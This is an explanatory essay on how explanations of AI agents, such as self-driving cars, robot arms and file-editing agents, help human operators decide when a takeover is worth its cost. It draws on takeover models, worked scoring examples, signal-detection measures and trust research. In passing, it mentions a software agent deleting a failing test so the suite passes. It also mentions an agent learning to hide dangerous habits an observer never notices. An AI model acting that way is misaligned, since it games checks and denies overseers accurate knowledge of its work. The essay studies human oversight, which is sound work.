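# Explaining an Agent's Behaviour So That a Human Can Decide When to Intervene

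## What is the operator deciding, and when is an intervention worth its cost?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as steering a car through traffic, moving a robot arm, or editing the files of a software project. Many agents run under the supervision of a person, the operator. An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, overrules or redirects the agent. If the operator also takes the controls for a while, the intervention is a takeover. Explanations of the agent's behaviour are supposed to help the operator decide when to intervene, by showing where the agent will manage alone and where it will not.

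The most familiar operator is a driver. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software changes lanes and makes turns but still requires a driver to monitor the road. The US road-safety regulator is investigating cars that ran red lights with the software engaged, and is asking, among other things, whether there was "prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond".

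As the car nears a red light without slowing, the driver has to judge whether it will brake late, as it did at the last three lights, or has missed the light. Braking when the car would have stopped anyway sacrifices a little comfort and time, but waiting to find out may leave no room to stop. The driver therefore acts on a forecast of what the car will do, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it improves that forecast.

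### States, policies and values

Much of the research on this problem concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trying actions and receiving numerical scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. An action is what the agent does next. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that might be small and positive for progress along the road and large and negative for a crash. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, or to assign probabilities to the possible actions.

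A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same total if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. At the red light, Q for braking might be 80 and Q for holding speed −200. Many agents learn estimates of the Q-values and choose the action with the highest estimate. These estimates can be wrong. An agent that badly overrates holding speed will run the light, and its estimates will show no sign of the error.

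Researchers sort explanations of such agents by scope. A local explanation accounts for a single action, for instance with a heat map of the parts of the camera image that most influenced the decision to brake. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance with clips of how the car behaves at different junctions. The operator usually gets a global explanation before the agent runs and a local one while it is running. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, prefer global explanations for takeovers, because an operator may not have time to take in an explanation of every situation and still decide at once. This argument is strong for cars, since a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 50 metres during two seconds of reading. It is much weaker for an agent that edits files, because the agent can wait for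 its operator to finish reading.

### Two models of a human who can stop the agent

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, wrote the stopping human into the mathematics. Their Termination Markov Decision Process, or TerMDP, adds an observer who watches the agent and may end the episode at any step. Every combination of state and action carries a cost, which stands for how much the observer dislikes it. The agent cannot see these costs. They add up as the episode goes on, and at each step the episode ends with probability

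1 / (1 + e^−(C − b))

where C is the cost accumulated so far and b is a constant that sets the observer's patience. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With b set at 4, for illustration, the chance of termination at each step is about 2% when the agent has accumulated no cost, 12% when C has reached 2, and 50% when C has reached 4. Costs can also be negative, so that good behaviour makes up for earlier faults. After termination the agent moves to a terminal state where every reward is zero.

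Such an observer is not Markovian. For example, a passenger who has put up with three sharp lane changes may stop the car at a fourth, even if it is milder than the first three.

The agent must infer the hidden costs from the terminations and then act so that fewer occur. Each step without a termination is also weak evidence that the observer did not much mind what the agent did. Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the costs that best explain when the observer did and did not terminate, and they include the running total of those estimates in the agent's state.

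Tennenholtz and colleagues tested their method on Backseat Driver, a game with an endless five-lane road in which the agent earns reward for overtaking. Five people reviewed recorded driving and ended it wherever they saw "continual discomfort", which gave 512 examples of termination. A model fitted to those examples then stood in for the observer during training. A standard learning method that ignored termination reached a mean reward of 4.9, Tennenholtz and colleagues' method reached 8.3, and a variant that also subtracted the predicted costs from the reward reached 11.8. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a model of human stopping, but no person supervised the agent live, so it doesn't show how the five people would have reacted to the improved agent.

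Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer collects more reward. Within the model this is true by construction, since the terminal state gives no reward. It is less reassuring about safety than it might seem, because the agent learns to avoid whatever the observer objects to, and a dangerous habit that the observer never notices carries no penalty in the model. Tennenholtz and colleagues also concede that the model is linear, meaning that dislikes add up, and that real preferences may not work that way.

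Menkes and colleagues kept the name TerMDP but changed who adapts. In their version, the agent and the human both have fixed policies. At each step the operator sees the current state and may take over. The human policy then runs for h steps before the agent resumes. Each takeover has a cost c to the team, a symbol that in the 2022 model stood for the observer's hidden dislike of a particular action. The agent's policy may be imperfect because of limited training data or model capacity, and the human's because the problem is hard and people see only part of it.

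This change makes the outcome depend entirely on the operator's understanding of the agent. The 2022 kind of observer can do the job without knowing anything about the agent, because the observer only has to object when displeased and the agent does the learning. When both policies are fixed, neither the agent's driving nor the human's can improve, so the operator can only choose when to switch from one to the other. That choice depends on the operator's mental model, which is their picture of what the agent will do and where it fails. Menkes and colleagues point out that an operator with a poor mental model can intervene too little, which leaves the team with the agent's mistakes, or intervene unnecessarily, which adds to the cost. They propose showing the operator selected clips of the agent before the drive, and they tried this with users on a small scale.

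Treating the agent as fixed is a simplification, and in cars the assumption holds only temporarily. Osmonbekov noted that Tesla was rolling out a new version of its software in November 2026. Each such update can change the agent's policy and leave drivers with a mental model of the old one.

### The takeover rule

The recast model implies a rule for when to take over. Let W(s) be the most reward the team can expect from state s onwards if the operator also chooses well at every later step. The operator has two choices in s.

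Taking over brings h steps of human reward, then whatever the team can earn from the state in which the human hands back control, minus the cost:

Takeover(s) = expected [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1)·r_h + γ^h·W(s_h)] under the human policy, − c

Leaving the agent alone brings one step of its reward, after which the operator faces the same choice in the next state:

Leave(s) = expected [r₁ + γ·W(s₁)] under the agent's policy

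The operator should take over when Takeover(s) is larger than Leave(s). W(s) is the larger of the two. If the team will end up in much the same position after h steps either way, and the operator would not otherwise intervene in that time, the rule simplifies to taking over when h steps of human control are better than h steps of the agent's control by more than c.

So a mistake by the agent warrants intervention only if the human would do better by enough to justify the switch. The full version of the rule also shows the value of waiting. An operator who leaves the agent alone for one step is still free to intervene afterwards, and loses little by waiting a second if taking over would work just as well then. At the red light, that second matters a great deal because W falls steeply once the car can no longer stop.

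Under the rule, an intervention is needed if it is worth its cost and needless if it is not. A missed intervention is one that would have been worth its cost but that the operator did not make. A driver who can't be sure what the car will do must apply the rule to expected rewards. If a car runs one red light in ten, taking over at every red light may be right, even though the car would have stopped nine times in ten.

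Menkes and colleagues observe that a best termination policy exists, given all the quantities, and that existing methods could find it by treating the takeover as an "option", the field's term for a series of actions treated as a single choice. But the operator usually does not know the agent's policy, which makes such solutions hard to use in practice. The paper does not solve for the best policy and leaves the matter to later research.

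### One hundred segments of road

A made-up example shows how much depends on the operator's judgement. On a road with 100 segments, the agent scores 10 points on 90 of them and 2 on the other 10, which might be junctions with faded markings. The human scores 9 on every segment. A takeover lasts one segment and deducts 3 points, so it gives a net score of 6 wherever it happens.

| What the operator does | Needed interventions made | Missed | Needless | Total score |
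|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 10 | 0 | 920 |
| Always intervenes | 10 | 0 | 90 | 600 |
| Chooses perfectly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Catches 8 bad segments, often takes over needlessly | 8 | 2 | 9 | 916 |
| Catches 8 bad segments, seldom takes over needlessly | 8 | 2 | 2 | 944 |

The fourth operator catches eight failures out of ten but scores lower than someone who never intervenes. A needed intervention gains 4 points (6 instead of 2) and a needless one loses 4 (6 instead of 10), so the operator's nine needless interventions outweigh the eight needed ones. The fifth operator catches the same number of failures with fewer needless interventions and scores 28 points higher, so a measure of detection has to count false alarms as well as catches.

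The same figures determine how likely a bad segment must be before the operator should take over. If the operator thinks a segment is bad with probability p, leaving the agent alone yields 10 − 8p on average and taking over yields 6, so taking over is better when p is above one half. Before any explanation, the operator knows only that one segment in ten is bad, so p is 0.1 and it is better to leave the agent alone. Even if taking over carried no penalty, doing so without an explanation would give a worse result on average, because the human is slightly worse than the agent on ordinary road. An explanation helps by separating the segments, raising p above one half for some and lowering it towards zero for the rest.

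The operator's errors matter less when takeovers have a lower cost. At a cost of 1 instead of 3, the fourth operator would score 950, well above the 920 for never intervening. The severity of the agent's failures matters even more. Suppose the cost is still 3, but the agent scores −50 on its bad segments because it sometimes crashes. Never intervening then yields 400, always intervening still yields 600, and a takeover is worthwhile once the operator puts the chance of a bad segment above one in fifteen. The fourth operator now scores 812, even with nine needless takeovers. An operator who seems to intervene too often may be responding sensibly to an agent that fails rarely but badly.

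The length of a takeover changes the answer too. If the operator must keep control for five segments, and only the first of them is bad, human control yields 45 minus 3, or 42. The agent would have scored 2 and then four tens, which is also 42. The gain has gone, although the failure is as real as before. Longer takeovers suit failures that come in clusters. (A driver who took over once and kept the wheel for the whole road would pay the cost only once and score 897, better than the 600 in the table but still short of the agent alone.)

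### Algorithms that choose the moment

Researchers can solve problems closely related to the takeover rule when a computer does the switching. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) let an algorithm decide at every step whether the human or the machine acts. It minimises the sum of three penalties: one for what happens in the environment, one for the burden of having a given party in control, and one for each switch. Like Menkes and colleagues, they assume that neither party behaves differently because of the switching. If the policies are unknown at the start, the algorithm estimates them over repeated episodes. It finds the best switching plan by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. In simulated driving around obstacles, it learned more efficiently than general-purpose methods. An operator at the wheel has to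 decide by judgement rather than from tables of observed behaviour, and has seen far fewer episodes than the algorithm.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds the chance that the human fails to take over. An attempted override has a cost whether or not it succeeds, so the advantage of human control has to exceed the switching cost divided by the probability that the override succeeds. On a bad segment of the invented road, the human does 7 points better than the agent and the switching cost is 3, so an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than three times in seven.

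Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude, with a second controller standing in for the human. The optimal rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was far from its target, did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switching, but the simple rule switched an average of 0.92 times per run and the optimal rule 1.8 times. It seems more likely that the simple rule switched at the wrong moments. A large error shows that the task is going badly, but not whether the human would do enough better from that point to justify switching. Because the test used a simulated human and one toy task, the results illustrate the logic but are weak evidence about real operators.

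The trade-off also applies to agents that carry out computer tasks in many steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation as the vehicle work to choose when a user should check such an agent's progress. It weighs the time spent confirming intermediate results against the time spent finding and redoing errors later. Among 48 participants, checking at the calculated points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking once at the end.

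### How people take over in practice

Whether a takeover is worthwhile depends on whose score the takeover rule uses. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which the system's limits require, from voluntary ones. In an earlier road study of the same speed-control function, drivers noted why they intervened. The most common reason was personal preference, such as wanting a different speed in a particular bend or a later, smoother slowing before a new limit. Many of these interventions are worth making if the score reflects the driver's wishes, even though they are needless by the function's own targets. When Schwager and colleagues let the function learn from such corrections, 43 people in a simulator intervened less often and were more satisfied, although nobody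 had explained anything to them. Interventions can therefore fall because the agent fits the operator better or because the operator is better informed, so a test of explanations has to hold the agent fixed.

In the model, the human is also equally good from the first step of a takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that control speed and steering under supervision. In 65.6% of the takeovers they analysed that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so control did not pass at a single instant. They also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision, at current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the handover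 than in the five seconds before.

A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody can say what the system would have done if left on, so this is not evidence that the drivers made things worse. But it does mean that the human's h steps start from the trouble the agent has got into. The 9 points in the example are for a human who takes over in time. If a late takeover lowers the human's score on a bad segment to 6, the gain from a needed intervention falls from 4 points to 1.

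People's reasons for stepping in also differ from what the rule prescribes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm through three tasks, and judged every action against a well-trained reference policy. By that measure, the robot's current action was about as good when people stepped in as when they did not, but interventions followed stretches in which the robot had stopped making progress or had slipped back. This supports the part of the 2022 model in which stopping depends on history, though a stall is not quite the same as accumulated dislikes. People's corrections were also worse than both the reference policy and human demonstrations, so estimating human skill from calm demonstrations would make takeovers look better than they are.

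The sample is small, with only eight people and one simulator, but the pattern makes sense for an operator who knows little about the agent and can see a stall but not a coming failure. It works tolerably when the robot is fumbling with an object and a few more seconds do no harm. At the red light, though, the operator may see no sign of failure until the car enters the junction.

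## What must an operator know about an agent to intervene well?

The takeover rule compares the expected reward if the agent carries on with the expected reward if the operator takes control, minus a penalty for switching. Operators can't calculate either value in real time, but they have to judge which is larger while there is still time to act. To support this judgement, an explanation must let the operator predict what the agent will do, show where the operator would do better by more than the switching penalty, and arrive early enough for the operator to take over.

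Being able to predict an agent's actions does not always help an operator decide when to intervene. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes now and then for no reason on an open road with no other vehicles nearby. Open road may make up much of a journey, so an explanation that tries to reproduce the agent's typical behaviour will spend much of its length on these lane changes. An operator could learn to predict every one of them and be no better at deciding when to take over, because they affect neither travel time nor safety. In critical states, the choice of action matters much more than usual, but these states may fill only a few seconds of a drive.

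The operator also needs to know how well they would do themselves, which an explanation of the agent cannot supply. Suppose fog covers one of the bad segments on the invented road. The agent still scores 2 there, but the fog lowers the operator's score from 9 to 4. Taking over now gains 2 points but carries a 3-point penalty, so the operator should leave the agent alone even when certain that it will fail.

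Third, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before the situation becomes irrecoverable. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people do or don't rely on machines, concludes that designers must fit the amount of information to the time available for the decision. A driver has little time to decide, and therefore has to do most of the learning beforehand. For an agent that edits files, the deadline is the first action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a folder that has no backup.

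### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn to predict failures in a simpler setting, where an AI system recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. They call the division between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They represent it as a function f that takes an input x and the system's answer h(x), and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" otherwise. The person's mental model is a second function, m, which maps the features the person can see to a guess of "true" or "false". If m gives "true" where f gives "false", the person accepts a wrong answer, which is a missed intervention. The opposite mismatch leads to a needless intervention.

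Bansal and colleagues call the boundary between a system's right and wrong answers parsimonious if a short description captures it. In their example, a system advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. If the system is wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure, the doctor could remember that. If it is also wrong about old patients with high blood pressure, its errors would be harder to remember.

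A boundary can also be blurred, or stochastic. The system might be wrong about only nine in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure, perhaps because it lacks relevant information, or because it uses information the doctor can't see. In the second case, two patients look identical to the doctor, but the system succeeds with one and fails with the other. Drivers probably meet this problem often, since two junctions that look alike from the driver's seat can differ in the camera image by a patch of glare. Finally, a boundary is harder to find when each case has more features, because every error has more possible explanations.

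To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues had online workers watch objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decide which were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin offered an answer each time. Workers who accepted the answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile if the chance of an error was below one in five. The rule for what counted as a defect was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

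Each condition had 25 workers, who got closer to the best possible decisions over time. They earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", marked Marvin's errors than when either of two combinations did, such as "red and square" or "small and circle". Earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

Noise in the pattern of Marvin's errors harmed workers' decisions more. In two conditions Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never wrong about the rest. The share of workers who chose correctly still rose over time, although at 70% there were more rounds in which fewer than half the workers accepted a correct answer from Marvin. In another condition Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of correct choices hardly improved from about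 one half.

The best strategy in that last condition was the same as in the others. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern still earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and accepting it inside the pattern lost 13 cents. A worker who had been told the pattern could have made money from the first round. Explanations should be most valuable in cases like this, where people learn poorly from experience.

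Even with a clean boundary, learning from experience was slow. Bansal and colleagues follow one worker whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45, and each wrongly accepted answer cancelled the earnings from four correct ones. One sentence about small circles would have prevented most of these losses. With a self-driving car, a person learning the same way would have had near misses instead. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior (2023)* proposes giving users such sentences, which developers write after testing how the system performs on particular groups of cases.

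There are two reasons for caution about these results. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and may also have dropped honest workers who never found the pattern, which would make learning look easier than it is. The compute button was also always right, so every error by Marvin was worth overriding. The experiment therefore tests whether people can predict failures, but doesn't compare Marvin with a fallible human. For an agent that acts over time, the operator also needs a different boundary, because the time to intervene can come before the error. If a car is going to run a red light, the operator has to act some way before the junction, when the car has not yet done anything wrong.

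An update can move the boundary people have learned. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment on the same platform in which an update at round 75 changed the pattern of errors that users had learned, and the team's performance fell. Bansal and colleagues note that this can happen even when the new version is more accurate. They recommend that developers try to avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

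### Does it help to know how the agent works?

Many explanations describe how a system works rather than how it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing how a system works improves oversight. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to use one to write a cover letter under time pressure. Some participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

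The people who had seen the fuller explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling well informed may have led them to trust the assistant too much. An earlier pilot with eight people found the opposite: 11% of the suggestions accepted by those with the fuller explanation contained errors, against 22% for the rest. The size and even the direction of the effect are therefore uncertain. The video was unlikely to help much, though, because the researchers inserted the mistakes at a fixed rate, and knowing how the assistant worked could not have helped anyone predict where they would appear.

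Knowing how an agent works matters more when it helps the operator predict failures. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, imagines a car that parks itself and is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. Herrmann argues that the driver should know whether the car lacks the sensors for this situation, misreads what they detect, or has a dirty camera, even if the driver can take control without knowing anything about the software. I think the best reason is that the cause helps the driver predict when the car will fail again. A dirty camera will cause trouble everywhere until somebody cleans it, while a missing sensor will cause the same trouble at every tree.

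Rismani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only the controls.

### What people do without an explanation

People who know nothing about an agent's weaknesses judge it by what they can see. Han et al. (2026) found in *Measuring User’s Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* that users of speech translation got better at judging it with practice, mainly by relying on surface-level signs of error. For the robot operators in the Q-OIL study, the main sign was a stall.

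Teegavarapu and colleagues logged 24 runs, totalling about 200,000 steps, and tested how well different rules predicted operators' interventions in held-out data. A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of them, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the robot's current action and 8% for random guesses made at the rate of real interventions. However, only 17.5% of the progress rule's alarms matched an intervention, so operators let many stalls pass. The operators had been told to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress, which may explain part of the pattern.

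To measure how poor the operators' corrections were, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot was from the goal after each human action, and divided this by the estimate for the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations that involved no rescue. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot got further from the goal. The human's action was still better than the robot's own choice in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the operator. These figures may somewhat understate how well the humans did, because the reference policy had its own way of doing each task, and a person who grasped an object from the other side could score badly with a workable plan.

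An operator who waits for a stall will miss an agent that moves steadily towards a wrong result. Without ever stalling, a robot might carry the wrong can to the bin, or a software agent might delete a failing test so that the test suite passes. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which went off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Treating a stall as the signal to intervene also leads to needless interventions, such as when a car is waiting for a gap in traffic. In both cases the operator needs to know what result the agent is heading for, and can't tell this from its speed.

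### Raising trust and calibrating it

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust the automation without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on.

They distinguish three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do. Calibration is the overall fit between the two. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, so an operator with poor resolution trusts good and bad performance almost equally. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the car to keep its lane but distrust it at traffic lights, and one with high temporal specificity would trust it less as rain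 began to fall.

The invented road shows why the overall level of trust is a poor target. The agent does badly on 10 of its 100 segments. The table gives the operator's total score under four sets of beliefs, first when a bad segment scores 2 and then when it scores −50 because of occasional crashes. In each case the operator applies the takeover rule to their beliefs.

| What the operator believes | Score if failures are mild | Score if failures are severe |
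|---|---|---|
| Every segment has a 60% chance of being bad | 600 | 600 |
| Every segment has a 10% chance of being bad | 920 | 600 |
| Every segment has a 1% chance of being bad | 920 | 400 |
| 12 segments are suspect (8 of them are bad), the rest are probably fine | 936 | 832 |

An operator who puts the chance of failure at 10% in every segment is right on average but can't tell one segment from another. When failures are mild, reassuring a nervous operator raises the score from 600 to 920, even though it doesn't help them identify any bad segments. When failures are severe, further reassurance lowers the score from 600 to 400. Only the operator with some resolution, meaning some ability to tell segments apart, does well in both cases. If operators in an experiment intervene less and score higher after an explanation, the explanation may therefore have only reassured them.

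Features unrelated to an agent's ability can easily raise people's trust in it. Lee and See report that people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images were more realistic, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Menkes and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations of an AI's recommendations did not always help people use them better. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", in part by showing how past performance depended on the situation.

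Telling people about an agent's faults need not stop them from relying on it. In the studies Lee and See reviewed, people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A small fault with unpredictable effects hurt trust more than a large but constant one, which is consistent with the trouble that Marvin's scattered errors caused. Both papers conclude that a simpler or slightly less accurate system may sometimes serve the team better, if people can learn where it fails. Herrmann adds that permanent suspicion is no solution, because owners should replace or reconfigure a system that needs constant monitoring and routine correction.

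### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this knowledge. Under the AI Act's human oversight rule, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products under Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that these dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 until an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 is not among the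 few provisions that apply to that section, according to the amending text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Article 14 also sets no test of whether an overseer has understood the system's limits.

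## How can one tell whether an explanation improved the interventions?

A simple test is to give an explanation to one group of operators but not another, and count how often each group intervenes. A lower count with explanations isn't enough to show improvement, because it may mean only that the explanation reassured people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), for example, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation from an AI about as accurate as themselves, whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

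### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates better judgement from greater trust. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The hit rate is how often the operator intervenes when an intervention is needed, and the false-alarm rate is how often the operator intervenes when none is needed. On the invented road, one operator took over on 8 of the 10 bad segments and 9 of the 90 good ones, which gives a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

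The theory assumes that each segment gives the operator an impression of danger, and that the operator takes over when the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Some good segments look alarming and some bad ones look harmless, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. It can be calculated from the two rates:

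d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, this operator's d′ is about 2.1.

An explanation that helps the operator tell good segments from bad ones raises d′, while one that only raises confidence in the agent leaves d′ unchanged and raises the threshold for intervening, so the operator makes fewer needed interventions as well as fewer needless ones. Suppose each kind cuts false alarms from 9 to 2. With the first, if the operator still catches 8 bad segments, d′ rises to about 2.9. With the second, the higher threshold also reduces the number of bad segments caught to about 5.5. The table gives the total scores when each takeover subtracts 3 points, as before, and the agent scores either 2 (mild) or −50 (severe) on a bad segment.

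| Operator | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | All interventions | d′ | Score, mild failures | Score, severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 9 | 17 | 2.1 | 916 | 812 |
| Tells segments apart better | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.9 | 944 | 840 |
| Is only more confident | 5.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 934 | 697 |

The explanation that only raised confidence looks best when judged by the number of interventions. As before, reassurance helps when failures are mild but hurts when they are severe. Even with mild failures, a person with a d′ of 2.1 can score at most about 934 on this road, so further reassurance can't raise the score to 944.

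The best threshold depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people who check AI-assisted work. In the terms used here, the operator should act once an impression is β times as likely on a bad segment as on a good one, where

β = (share of good segments / share of bad ones) × (loss from a needless intervention / gain from a needed one)

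When failures are mild, β is 9 × 4/4, or 9. It falls to 9 × 4/56, or about 0.64, when they are severe, so the operator should intervene on much weaker signs of failure. An operator with a d′ of 2.1 who followed this rule would intervene about 27 times, 18 of them needlessly, and score 832, which is 20 points more than the operator who intervened 17 times. A good explanation of a dangerous agent may therefore increase the number of interventions.

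d′ is a noisy measure. If the first operator had caught nine bad segments instead of eight, which could easily be luck, d′ would have been 2.6. An operator who catches all ten has an infinite d′, so the usual correction adds one half to each count, turning 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. Researchers therefore need many failures, many operators or both. d′ also depends on how they divide up a drive. Cutting it into shorter segments adds segments in which the operator rightly did nothing, which lowers the false-alarm rate and raises d′ even though the operator behaved the same.

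Someone also has to decide which interventions were needed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who stepped in because of a personal preference, like the drivers who wanted a different speed in a bend, and others who took over to prevent a mistake they could not undo. A researcher who counts an intervention as needed only when the agent actually made an error would label both kinds false alarms.

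Even a well-measured d′ is not enough to tell why an operator misses failures. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a poor interface or too little time can keep people from noticing a cue. Explaining what the cue means would not help them much.

### Score, timing and control

The team's score, after subtracting the penalty for interventions, is the most direct measure of whether the operator did well. It can't show why, since both explanations in the table raise it when failures are mild. It is also noisy when failures are rare and severe. On the invented road, one missed severe failure lowers the score as much as 14 needless interventions, so one or two crashes could decide a comparison of two small groups.

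Hit rate and d′ don't depend on whether takeovers come in time, but the score does. The operator with a d′ of 2.9 scores 944 if every takeover comes in time. If all eight needed takeovers come late, each gains 1 point instead of 4, and the score falls to 920, the same as for someone who never intervenes. A useful measure of timing is how many seconds the operator had left to prevent the failure when they took over.

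Explanations can delay people's responses. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who received the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on screen. The explanation's style also changed how often people relied on the AI, without a corresponding change in their overall accuracy.

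How well a person controls the system after taking over needs its own measure, because a well-timed intervention can still go badly. In a car, researchers could record how close the driver came to other vehicles and whether the car was in a safe position when the driver handed back control. The best comparison is the same person driving the same stretch manually from the start. An explanation might improve only this measure, if a driver who knows what has gone wrong recovers more smoothly.

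Researchers also report the share of time under human control, which can move in the opposite direction from the number of takeovers. *AURA* (2026), a system in which a person and an AI share control of navigation in cities, illustrates this with 29 partly simulated scenarios. When its developers assumed longer takeovers, of up to three seconds, the share of time under human control rose, but takeovers became less frequent because one long takeover replaced several short ones. An explanation that led people to keep control for longer would therefore score better on one measure and worse on the other.

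### What researchers measure instead

Experiments with live takeovers are expensive, so researchers often measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust the agent or how well they predict its next action. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both substitutes against real decisions. Its simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

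In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations along with both types of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Share who trusted this AI more, after predicting | 58% | 42% |
| Share who trusted this AI more, after deciding | 35% | 65% |
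| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two answers, so anyone who was right when the AI was wrong had overruled it. With the similar plates, people had a hit rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, for a d′ of about 1.1. With the ingredient lists, the rates were 48% and 19%, for a d′ of about 0.8. People making real decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, even though the lists helped them less with the AI's errors.

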